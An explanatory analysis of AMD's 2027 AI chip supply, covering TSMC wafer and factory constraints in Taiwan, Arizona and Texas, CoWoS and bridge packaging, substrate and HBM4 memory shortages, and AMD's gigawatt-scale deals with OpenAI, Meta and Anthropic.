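The complaint behind the joke seems real. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, also attributes TSMC's full wafer order book to a shortage of chipmaking tools. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that add and remove thin layers of material. Each wafer has to pass through all of these machines many times, so a shortage of ASML's machines limits a production line's output even if it has plenty of Lam's.

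Wei also had an interest in blaming his suppliers. According to Chiam and colleagues, the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. Equipment makers expand when they expect orders, so TSMC's caution probably contributed to the shortage Wei blamed on them.

In March, the same authors thought TSMC was limited instead by a lack of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. Both explanations may be correct at different times, since machines become the constraint only after TSMC has built the space for them. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years, until about March 2028.

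Even a machine delivered on schedule takes a long time to increase chip output. After installation, TSMC has to adjust the line and show that it produces chips at an acceptable yield. TrendForce (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that this can take up to a year, and that the most advanced chips may take longer because their production involves more than 1,000 steps. Epoch AI allows about 16 more weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the finished accelerator.

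Machines that reach new factories in 2027 will mostly add to the supply of 2028. An accelerator that ships on December 31, 2027 needs its dies by about mid-September. If a new line takes a full year to start delivering dies, its machines had to be in place by September 2026.

TSMC can raise output faster by adding machines to a line that already works, so some of the equipment that arrives in early 2027 should still help that year. It can also run existing lines above their rated capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected this at N3 in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some production steps to other factories to make room. TSMC can't repeat that gain every year.

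TSMC's large investment plans mostly concern later years. It plans to spend $265 billion in the United States, a figure it confirmed after President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ceremony, according to 愛傳媒. In July it told investors that it would build 13 advanced factories in Taiwan over the next few years, as 三立新聞網 reported in *台積法說／加碼千億後美國總共幾座廠？* (2026). It said the pace of construction in Arizona would depend on the market and costs.

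AMD's best chance of getting extra wafers in 2027 is that another customer gives some up, and phone makers are the most likely to do so. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% in 2026 as memory prices pushed up the cost of a handset. If sales stay weak into 2027, phone makers may cut their N2 orders, and AMD is one of the few AI chip designers ready to use those wafers.

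## A TSMC factory in Texas and the expansion in Arizona

TSMC's newest American factories will add very little to AMD's supply in 2027. TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, already makes dies for some of AMD's server CPUs and may make more. The second should start volume production in the second half of 2027, too late for most of its chips to reach customers that year. TSMC has also proposed a factory in Texas, but hasn't decided to build it and doesn't plan to make chips there before 2031.

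### Su's answer about Texas

About a week before Su's October visit to Taipei, Reuters reported that TSMC was evaluating an investment in Texas. When a reporter asked her whether TSMC had discussed it with AMD, she spoke instead about AMD's need for wafers and its plans for three to five years ahead, according to AsiaOne.

Su's vague comments don't show whether AMD and TSMC had discussed Texas. TSMC didn't publicly confirm its interest in the state until October 15, so Su had good reason not to disclose a key supplier's plan first, but she might have been just as vague if there had been no talks. Some discussion is plausible, because Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company plans its capacity with its customers. But such planning is routine and doesn't mean that AMD has promised to buy wafers from Texas or to help pay for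 a factory there.

AMD presumably wants more wafers from TSMC and would probably be glad to get some of them from Texas, but Su's remarks suggest that she had a date much later than 2027 in mind. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new fab, or chip factory, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full volume. The total of three to five years matches the range Su gave for AMD's planning. A fab started in October 2026 would therefore reach full volume between late 2029 and late 2031. AMD's 2027 supply has to come from factories that already existed, or that TSMC had nearly finished, when Su spoke.

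### Two proposals in neighboring counties

Wei told investors on October 15 that TSMC was looking for more capacity outside Arizona and had sent teams to Texas, which was one option, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. He also confirmed talks with Musk about Terafab, a chip factory that Musk's SpaceX plans to build in Texas. TSMC would take part only if it ran the factory itself. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) also reports that TSMC was only evaluating a collaboration.

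This was a change from April, when an analyst asked Wei about Terafab as a possible competitor. He replied that there were "no shortcuts" in chipmaking and estimated how long a new fab takes.

On November 23 TSMC applied to Texas for a tax break on a factory of its own, as 謝 (2026) reported in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*. The site is south of College Station in Brazos County. The project is easy to confuse with Terafab, whose site is in neighboring Grimes County.

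| | TSMC's proposal | Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | TSMC | SpaceX |
| County | Brazos | Grimes |
| School districts | College Station | Anderson-Shiro and Iola |
| Planned cost | $22.6 billion | $55 billion at first, up to $119 billion |
| Estimated school-tax savings | $354 million | $1.66 billion |
| Products | Logic chips at 2 nanometers or better | Chips for satellites and for data centers in space |

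*Why a Texas school district has a say* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes TSMC's proposal, and *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* (Leinfelder, 2026) describes Terafab. SpaceX was also months ahead of TSMC with its paperwork. *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption* (Uko, 2026) reports that Grimes County had approved a 35-year exemption from county property taxes by early June.

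The SpaceX and TSMC projects have different owners, sites and tax agreements, but the talks between TSMC and Musk could still connect them. TSMC might run a fab for SpaceX, build its own in the next county, do both or do neither. It doesn't appear to have explained publicly how the two plans relate. The Reuters report and the question to Su came before TSMC's application, so it isn't clear which possibility they concerned.

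TSMC is a long way from making anything in Brazos County. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reports that the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, has recommended TSMC's application for a tax break, and that College Station's school district will hold a public hearing on December 10. The district and the governor must both approve the tax break. Even then, TSMC can decide not to build, and it told the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS that the plan wasn't final.

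The state's tax estimates assume construction from 2027 to 2031. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing lists $14 billion of tools and equipment, most of it budgeted for 2030. A fab can't make chips without those machines, so even quick approval in December wouldn't bring production forward by much.

A Texas factory might not add to TSMC's total capacity, either. The application names a new site in Arizona as an alternative, and *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) reports that Arizona is now a lower priority for further growth. A company asking for a tax break has a reason to name a rival site even if it would not build there. But if TSMC is choosing between the two states, choosing Texas would change where AMD's future wafers are made more than how many are made.

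Terafab looks even less useful to AMD, since SpaceX wants it for its own chips. It could hurt AMD in the near term, because SpaceX would compete with TSMC to equip the Grimes County factory with many of the same machines that TSMC already can't get quickly enough. SpaceX's first orders are unlikely to affect 2027 much, but they could slow the later expansion that Su was asking for.

### From a finished building to a finished chip

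The second Phoenix fab gives a good idea of how long a fab takes to reach volume production once the building is complete. Construction finished in 2025. TSMC planned to install the machines during 2026 and start volume production on N3 in the second half of 2027, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is at least a year and a half, even after TSMC brought the date forward because customers wanted chips sooner.

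After the machines are in place, TSMC has to bring the line up to an acceptable yield. This is easier with N3 because TSMC has made N3 chips in Taiwan for years and can reuse much of what it learned.

Each customer then has to qualify its own designs on the new line, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains. This means checking that chips from Phoenix work as well and as reliably as the same chips from Taiwan. A customer that qualifies its designs late may have to wait for its first shipments even when the line is running well.

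The dies also need packaging. TSMC began early construction work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, but it hasn't said which products the plant will handle or when. Until the plant opens, customers who need TSMC's advanced packaging will have to send dies made in Phoenix elsewhere, so the new Arizona wafer factories don't relieve a packaging shortage.

A fab also ships few chips in the first months of volume production. TSMC began volume production on N2 in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025, but it listed no N2 revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and N2 brought in only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second. The delay arises because each wafer takes months to process and because TSMC increases the number of wafers it starts slowly. The second Phoenix fab may ramp faster because N3 is an older process, but most of its early output will probably reach customers in 2028.

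The Phoenix start date could slip as well. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion, but by December Wei was blaming equipment makers for the wafer shortage. TSMC still targets the second half of 2027 for Phoenix. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter, but TSMC itself has specified only the second half.

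The table shows TSMC's progress on four of its Phoenix fabs as of early December 2026. It omits only the fourth fab, for which TSMC was still applying for permits in January.

| Phoenix fab | Stage | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Running | N4 (4 nm) | Since late 2024 |
| Second | Building finished in 2025 | N3 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction | N2 and A16, a later process in the same family | By the end of the decade |
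| Fifth | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | Not announced for this fab | No date |

If the fifth fab takes the three to five years that Wei described, it will reach full volume between late 2029 and late 2031.

### The investment is still $265 billion

The $265 billion that TSMC has promised already includes the $100 billion it announced in July, according to GeekRadar. Some reports of the December groundbreaking gave the impression that TSMC had promised more. EconoTimes ran the headline "TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion" that day, although the summary below it said that formal statements still listed $265 billion.

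Even the real $100 billion has no firm schedule. Analysts asked twice on the July call when TSMC would spend it. Wei gave no dates but said the money would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. Nobody can convert the total into wafers for a particular year, and the investment doesn't commit TSMC to allocating any of those wafers to AMD.

### What AMD plans to make in Phoenix

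AMD has already tested and validated its fifth-generation EPYC server CPUs in Phoenix. It intends to make the sixth generation, which includes Venice, there on TSMC's 2-nanometer process, and years later to use TSMC's A14 process there for products it hasn't named. GeekRadar notes that AMD gave no date for making the sixth generation in Phoenix.

That generation is already on sale, but its 2-nanometer dies come from Taiwan, where TSMC runs N2 at its Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites. TSMC's third Phoenix fab is due to be the first there to use N2, and the company expects it to reach volume production by the end of the decade. If that happens in 2029 or 2030, Venice will be three or four years old, and AMD will probably want the newest wafers for its successors. TSMC is trying to speed up its Arizona schedule and may shorten the wait somewhat, but it would need an extraordinary acceleration to make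 2-nanometer CPUs for AMD in Phoenix in 2027.

A14 will take longer still. TSMC plans to begin volume production in 2028, but Phoenix will probably get the node after Taiwan does. Wei said in April that TSMC gives its newest node priority on its land in Taiwan, because production has to stay close to research and development while engineers are still improving the process.

AMD's announcement mostly covers where it will make its chips and gives no quantities. Manufacturing in Arizona makes sense because it would protect AMD against a disruption in Taiwan and please customers who want American-made processors. But making Venice dies there adds to supply only if the Arizona wafers are in addition to those AMD would have had in Taiwan, rather than replacing some of them.

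### Which sites could help in 2027

The first Phoenix fab is the only American site likely to matter much to AMD in 2027. It already makes dies for AMD, so AMD wouldn't have to wait for a new building to get extra wafers there. Those wafers could be used for older EPYC processors, but not for MI455X accelerators.

AMD would have to compete for those wafers with much larger customers. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from the Arizona plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar.

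The second fab will make wafers on N3, which AMD needs for the MI455X's supporting dies, but AMD hasn't announced any N3 product for Phoenix. Even if TSMC started volume production on July 1, the fab's first sellable dies would probably arrive around or after mid-September, the deadline for dies to go into accelerators that ship in 2027.

The second fab could help AMD indirectly if another company moved its N3 orders to Phoenix and left room for AMD on the lines in Taiwan. This could add only a few accelerators in 2027, because TSMC would have to free those lines well before the end of the year. It could help more in 2028.

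TSMC's best chance of making more N3 wafers in time is in Taiwan. In April it said that a new N3 fab in Tainan would begin volume production in the first half of 2027, up to a year before Phoenix, and that it was also converting 5-nanometer machines in Tainan to N3. The new fab will ramp up gradually, and AMD will have to compete for its output, but an N3 wafer that leaves Tainan in the summer can still go into an accelerator that AMD ships in 2027.

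## Packaging and memory: which of them limits AMD's shipments

HBM4 memory is more likely than packaging to limit how many accelerators AMD ships in 2027. AMD can partly work around a packaging shortage by having companies other than TSMC package its server CPUs, which frees TSMC's lines for accelerators. It has no similar option for memory, because only three companies make most of the world's HBM and every MI455X needs 12 stacks. AMD says it has secured enough of both to meet its 2027 forecast, so the shortages mainly limit how far it can exceed that forecast.

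### How CoWoS joins the dies and the memory

An HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 separate connections, so an accelerator with 12 stacks needs almost 25,000. The wires on an ordinary circuit board are far too wide to fit that many into a few centimeters. CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, solves this with an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that sits under the dies. The main steps are:

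1. TSMC builds many interposers side by side on a wafer.
2. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks next to each other on each interposer and bonds them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
3. It fills the gaps with resin and grinds down the back of the wafer until it reaches the vertical connections that run through it.
4. It cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each one on a substrate, the board that connects the package to the rest of the server.
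5. After adding a lid, it or a partner tests the finished part.

A "CoWoS wafer" in an industry forecast is a wafer of interposers, separate from the N2 and N3 wafers that hold AMD's circuits. A large accelerator takes up so much of an interposer wafer that TSMC gets only a few from each one.

A failed bond at this stage can ruin a package that already contains good dies and 12 good HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS packaging takes place about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so a part that AMD ships on December 31, 2027 needs its HBM by early November.

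Epoch also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025. AI companies can take wafers from phone makers, but almost nobody outside AI uses CoWoS or HBM. AMD can therefore get more of either only if suppliers expand or a rival gets less.

### The bridge AMD uses for its server CPUs

AMD's alternative to CoWoS is the elevated fanout bridge, or EFB. It uses fine silicon wiring only where two dies meet, in a small bridge embedded in the package beneath their edges. The bridge carries signals between the dies, while power and other signals go around it through coarser, cheaper wiring.

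Some versions of CoWoS also use small bridges, so who does the packaging matters more for AMD's supply than the use of bridges. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, explains that outside packaging companies can assemble EFB on a standard substrate using existing production lines. AMD already used EFB with HBM in its MI250X accelerator in 2021.

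For now, though, AMD is expanding EFB mainly for Venice. In May AMD said it was developing and qualifying the wafer-based version with the Taiwanese packaging companies ASE and SPIL. It said it had also qualified a version with Powertech (PTI) that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Rectangular packages fit a panel with less waste at the edges, which should lower the cost.

Powertech won't add much in early 2027. *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026) reports that the company plans to start mass production on panels by the middle of the year and that AMD and Broadcom have booked most of the capacity. ASE and SPIL can help sooner. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported in November that TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full and that TSMC was giving priority to accelerators, so orders for server CPUs were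 moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which offer similar packaging.

### What 530,000 wafers would mean

Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports an estimate that AMD will need about 530,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, up from 130,000 in 2026. AMD's share of total demand would rise from 9% to 20%. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes a forecast of the same shift to Morgan Stanley.

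Dividing AMD's wafers by its share of total demand gives a total of about 1.44 million wafers in 2026 and 2.65 million in 2027. The table uses those totals and Nvidia's share for each year from the same estimate.

| CoWoS demand, in wafers | 2026 | 2027 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 | 400,000 | 33% |
| Nvidia | 771,000 | 1,208,000 | 437,000 | 36% |
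| Everyone else | 543,000 | 912,000 | 369,000 | 31% |
| Total | 1,444,000 | 2,650,000 | 1,206,000 | 100% |

AMD would account for a third of the growth in demand despite starting with less than a tenth of the market. It would add almost as much demand as Nvidia, so its plans would be one of the main causes of a packaging shortage in 2027.

More than half of AMD's increase comes from CPUs. In the estimate, Venice grows from 50,000 wafers in 2026 to 270,000 in 2027, while everything else, presumably almost all accelerators, grows from 80,000 to 260,000. Those 260,000 wafers are about 10% of total demand, and AMD's likely share of the computing power sold in 2027 is also around a tenth.

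The fourfold rise also exaggerates how much more AMD will produce. Earlier EPYC processors used simpler packaging, so every Venice that replaces an older CPU adds to demand for advanced packaging even if AMD sells no more CPUs in total.

The Venice figures aren't separate evidence of strong demand, either. The same estimate puts AMD's Venice shipments at 1.25 million CPUs in 2026 and 6.75 million in 2027, which works out to exactly 25 per wafer in both years. The analysts probably started from a sales forecast and divided by 25. If AMD sells fewer CPUs than forecast, the wafer estimate will be too high by the same proportion.

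The accelerator figure may be too high as well. If AMD used 260,000 wafers to make the 1.9 million accelerators that UBS expects, it would get about 7 from each wafer. At that rate, the million accelerators that fit AMD's 3 gigawatts of planned deployments would need only about 137,000 wafers. AMD doesn't publish how many MI455Xs fit on a wafer, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 530,000 wafers is near the top of what AMD could use.

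These figures all describe demand, and TSMC hasn't said it will give AMD 530,000 wafers or any other number. Even Nvidia may not get everything it wants. Bajarin (2026), in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, reported in March that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 wafers for 2026, well below the 771,000 in the table, although the two numbers come from different analysts at different times.

### How short of packaging TSMC will be

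Analysts disagree about whether the CoWoS shortage is ending. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection from the research firm TrendForce that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by year-end, and concludes that memory has replaced packaging as the main constraint. Bajarin expected a deficit of 25–30% to last through 2027.

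The two forecasts cover different periods, and the 10% is a poor guide to a year in which demand may grow by more than 80%. TSMC's expansion plans allow a rough calculation for 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, rising to 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports industry talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

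The result depends on how early in 2027 TSMC reaches 200,000 a month and on who packages Venice. The percentages below are the share of demand TSMC couldn't meet.

| TSMC's capacity | Wafers in 2027 | Shortfall if TSMC packages Venice | Shortfall if other companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 200,000 a month by December | 1.98 million | 25% | 17% |
| Reaches 200,000 a month by mid-year, then stays there | 2.19 million | 17% | 8% |

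The same method gives a shortfall of about 17% for 2026, within TrendForce's range, so the method doesn't seem badly wrong. Bajarin's lower figure of 25% is plausible for 2027 if TSMC expands gradually and also has to package AMD's CPUs. The shortfall would be much smaller if TSMC expanded early and the CPUs were packaged elsewhere, and smaller still if AMD needs fewer than 530,000 wafers.

The calculation assumes that TSMC's machines arrive on time. In July, Chen reported that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC still hadn't decided how to divide its orders among the equipment makers. Machines ordered in December 2026 would arrive between July and September 2027, in time to package some accelerators for that year. A new wafer factory takes years to build, so TSMC has a better chance of relieving a packaging shortage than a wafer shortage within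 2027.

Other companies can also relieve AMD's part of the shortage. If ASE, SPIL and Powertech packaged every Venice, AMD would need about 260,000 CoWoS wafers from TSMC instead of 530,000. That is still twice AMD's total for 2026, but TSMC is much more likely to agree to it.

### Substrates and AMD's $10 billion

Changing the packaging method doesn't avoid the substrate shortage, because CoWoS and EFB packages both need substrates. A substrate has many layers of copper wiring separated by insulating film. It spreads the package's fine connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. Larger packages need larger substrates with more layers, and a single flaw can make the whole substrate useless.

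High-end substrates were already short in 2026, and *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that the shortage will probably worsen in 2027 and 2028. According to Borecraft, the three Taiwanese makers that AMD works with, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, are sold out and have orders into 2028 and 2029.

Nvidia is paying in advance for new capacity at the substrate makers Unimicron, Ibiden of Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea, to raise their output to 2.5 times the current level within three years, or about 36% a year on average. Demand for CoWoS packages could grow by more than 80% in 2027. Substrate makers may be able to move some capacity from PC processors to AI chips as PC sales fall, but probably not enough to close a gap that large.

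The timing doesn't help much for 2027 either, because the Unimicron expansion that Nvidia is supporting should start production in the second quarter of that year and reach full use only in mid-2028.

AMD's investment of more than $10 billion in Taiwan covers substrates and packaging. AMD named its packaging partners and the three substrate makers in May, but it didn't say how much each would receive, or how many packages the money would add and when. Borecraft describes the program as lasting three years, which would average a little over $3 billion a year.

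That is a large sum in this part of the industry. Unimicron bought an existing plant in September 2026 for just over $300 million, according to Wang. AMD could pay for a lot of equipment and floor space, and its willingness to share the risk gives suppliers a reason to expand before they are sure of demand. Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) reports that Su said in October AMD would invest more because demand still exceeded supply.

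But the money doesn't give AMD control of its suppliers. Wang reports that substrate makers are spreading their capacity among several customers, including AMD, Intel and Broadcom, in case AI demand falls. AMD and Nvidia are both supporting Unimicron, and each presumably expects some priority in return.

AMD's spending will probably help Venice most in 2027, since ASE and SPIL can add machines to existing lines. New substrate plants will take longer, and most of their output will come in 2028 or later.

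### How HBM4 works and why it uses so much factory capacity

Ordinary server memory, DDR5, consists of memory chips laid flat on a small circuit board. To make HBM, manufacturers stack memory dies and connect them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon. A 36-gigabyte stack has 12 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, and a base die underneath passes data between them and the processor.

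In earlier generations, memory makers built the base die with much the same process as the memory above it. HBM4's base die is made with a logic process, like the ones foundries use for processors, to run faster on less power. Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometer process and says a stack can transfer up to 3.3 terabytes a second, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. Memory makers now have to make two kinds of silicon well and get them to work together. In Singal's article, Faruqui calls this change one of the main risks to AMD's 2027 supply.

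A stack works only if all 12 of its memory dies are good and properly bonded, so small losses compound. If each die has a 99% chance of meeting that standard, about 89% of stacks will work. At 98%, only about 78% will. The 99% and 98% figures are invented because memory makers don't publish theirs. Improving from 98% to 99% would yield 13% more stacks from the same number of dies. An early HBM4 line can therefore increase its output a lot without new machines, or fall well short of plan because of a problem that looks minor.

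Memory makers also test how fast each stack runs. A stack that is too slow for one customer's accelerator may be fast enough for another's, so the number of usable stacks depends partly on who is buying.

HBM needs about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary server memory, according to Bajarin. Its vertical wires and wide data connections take up space on each die, so a wafer holds fewer gigabytes. Manufacturers also lose some good dies when stacks fail, and HBM's extra production steps take up machine time. Bajarin estimates that HBM production has removed 30% of the world's capacity for standard server memory.

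### How much memory AMD needs

Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, or 12 stacks of 36 gigabytes. A Helios rack with 72 of them has 864 stacks and about 31 terabytes. AMD's needs for the year are:

| MI455X accelerators | HBM4 stacks | Total HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 9 million | 324,000 terabytes |
| 1 million | 12 million | 432,000 terabytes |
| 1.9 million | 22.8 million | 821,000 terabytes |

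AMD would have to buy somewhat more than this, because some packages fail. If 5% failed and their memory was lost too, a million finished accelerators would require about 12.6 million stacks.

Making the stacks for a million accelerators would use as much factory capacity as making about 1.3 million terabytes of ordinary memory. AMD's *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026* (2026) recommends 2,304 gigabytes for a typical two-processor server that runs AI models, so the same capacity could make the memory for more than 560,000 of those servers.

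AMD's CPUs need even more memory in total. At AMD's recommended 1,152 gigabytes per processor, 6.75 million Venice CPUs would need about 7.8 million terabytes of ordinary memory. Making that memory would take six times as much factory capacity as making the HBM for a million accelerators. Many customers will install less than AMD recommends, and AMD may not sell that many CPUs. But even at 512 gigabytes each, memory for 6.75 million CPUs would take well over twice as much capacity as the HBM.

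Server CPUs don't need HBM, but AMD's CPU business still depends on memory makers. AMD can sell a CPU without memory and count the revenue while the customer or server maker waits months for the modules needed to use it. A CPU shipped in 2027 may not add to AI compute until much later.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and Su's visit to South Korea

AMD relies most on Samsung for HBM4. Samsung (2026) announced that the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in March, under which Samsung would supply HBM4 for the MI455X and work with AMD on DDR5 for EPYC processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products* adds that Samsung was already the main memory supplier for the MI350X and MI355X, and that AMD wanted to secure enough memory for the new products' full life cycle.

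A memorandum of understanding usually records what companies intend to do without obliging them to buy or sell a particular amount. AMD and Samsung gave no quantities. They may have signed firm contracts since then without announcing them.

Samsung is also selling HBM4 to Nvidia. The day before it signed the memorandum with AMD, it promoted the HBM4 it was mass-producing for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to HotHardware's *AMD Taps Samsung As Primary HBM4 Partner For Instinct MI455X AI GPUs*. TechSoda reports that Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June. Early estimates put SK Hynix's share of Nvidia's Rubin orders at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%.

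This division gives AMD some bargaining power with Samsung, which has room to grow and less business from Nvidia than SK Hynix does. It also leaves AMD exposed if Samsung has trouble with yields. AMD can't easily switch suppliers, because SK Hynix has committed much of its output to Nvidia and an accelerator designer has to test and approve each supplier's HBM4 with its own chip before using it.

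Su visited both companies on October 7, the day after her remarks in Taipei. She met SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, and then spent more than three hours at Samsung with Jun Young-hyun, who runs its chip business, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*. *AMD 리사 수 방한, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 만난다* (고, 2026) reports that HBM4 was on the agenda at both meetings. *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) describes the trip as an effort to strengthen AMD's HBM supply before the company increases accelerator shipments.

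The visit shows that memory was a priority for AMD, but neither meeting produced an announced contract. In return for its memory, Samsung hopes to win foundry orders from AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. 권 and 황 cite a forecast from the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities that AMD could make some processors on Samsung's 2-nanometer process in the first half of 2028. AMD hasn't confirmed this, but promising Samsung foundry work could help AMD get more HBM before then.

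### Which shortage is likely to limit AMD

At a UBS conference on December 1, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said that memory was still constraining the whole industry and that some suppliers expected shortages to last through 2030. But AMD had secured memory, substrates and advanced packaging to support its 2027 forecast, according to 东方财富网's *内存短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said that nothing had happened to make the company reconsider growth of more than 80%, and that customers needed more than AMD was forecasting.

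AMD's claim that it has enough supply to meet its own forecast is believable. AMD knew what suppliers had promised when it set the forecast, and it repeated the forecast a month later, so having to cut it would be embarrassing.

Other companies also expect memory to stay scarce. Antonio Neri, chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), said that some memory parts were taking more than 40 weeks to arrive and that supplies might stay short until late 2028 or beyond, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that the 2027 shortage could be worse than 2026's, according to Fan's *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (2026).

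The 2030 date deserves the most doubt. Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts and accept higher prices. In many past cycles, high prices also led memory makers to build too many factories. Neri's evidence is stronger because HPE buys memory and faces the 40-week waits itself, but HPE also benefits if its customers order servers early.

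These warnings are mostly about memory in general, and HPE buys large amounts of ordinary server memory, so they don't prove that HBM4 will limit the MI455X. But HBM and ordinary memory are made in many of the same factories, so a severe shortage of one makes it harder for manufacturers to make more of the other.

Falling PC sales could ease the memory shortage for AMD's CPUs. Papermaster expects the PC market to shrink in 2027 and thinks this would leave more memory for servers (Roach, 2026, *AMD CTO says high RAM prices 'will free up more memory'*). Accelerators would benefit much less, because manufacturers can't turn finished PC memory into HBM. They could make more HBM on the production lines that become free, but they would need extra equipment for the vertical wires and the stacking.

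Memory is a greater risk than packaging to AMD's accelerator shipments, as a 20% shortfall in each shows. Suppose AMD plans to make a million accelerators and 6.75 million Venice CPUs, and needs the estimated 530,000 wafers of packaging capacity to do so. If it gets only 424,000 wafers, it can still make all the accelerators, which need 260,000. The other 164,000 would be enough for about 4.1 million CPUs, and ASE and SPIL could package some of the remaining CPUs. If AMD instead gets 20% less HBM4 than it needs, it can make only 800,000 accelerators, however much packaging it has.

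This assumes that TSMC can use the same lines for both products, which may be only partly true. AMD would also lose a lot of CPU sales in the first case, at a time when customers are short of CPUs too. But it could at least choose between the two products, whereas nothing can replace the missing HBM.

Among the inputs AMD says it has secured, HBM4 seems the most likely to arrive late or in smaller amounts than promised. TSMC has years of experience with CoWoS, while memory makers are still learning to produce HBM4 in large volumes. If Samsung's yields are lower than expected in early 2027, AMD will have few other approved stacks to buy and will find it hard to make up the lost accelerator production later in the year. N3 wafers could still turn out to be scarcer than either packaging or memory, and a substrate shortage would affect both products at once.

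## Who receives the additional chips and when they can run

AMD has probably promised most of its 2027 accelerators to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. If each of them gets its first gigawatt of chips by the end of the year, about half a gigawatt will be left for all other buyers. That is around 2% of the AI compute the industry is likely to sell in 2027. Most smaller companies will have to rent AMD's accelerators or use AI services that run on them. Chips that AMD ships late in the year may not run until 2028.

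### The three gigawatt agreements

AI companies measure their largest chip orders in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a data center can run. The table shows AMD's three gigawatt-scale agreements. OpenAI (2025) announced one, AMD (2026) announced another, and AMD announced the third, with Anthropic, in July 2026.

| Customer | Announced | Total | First gigawatt | Financial tie |
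|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | Deployment starts in the second half of 2026 | OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Shipments start in the second half of 2026 | Meta can buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Deployment starts in the first half of 2027 | AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

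The agreements total 14 gigawatts, which would take almost five years to fill at 2027's likely pace of about 3 gigawatts a year. On a call with analysts, AMD (2026) described the Meta agreement as 6 gigawatts over five years, but Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, which is one cent a share for both companies according to ABI Research. Meta can claim its first batch after AMD ships the first gigawatt, and must buy all 6 gigawatts to get the last. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, the highest at $600, and Meta must meet technical and commercial conditions.

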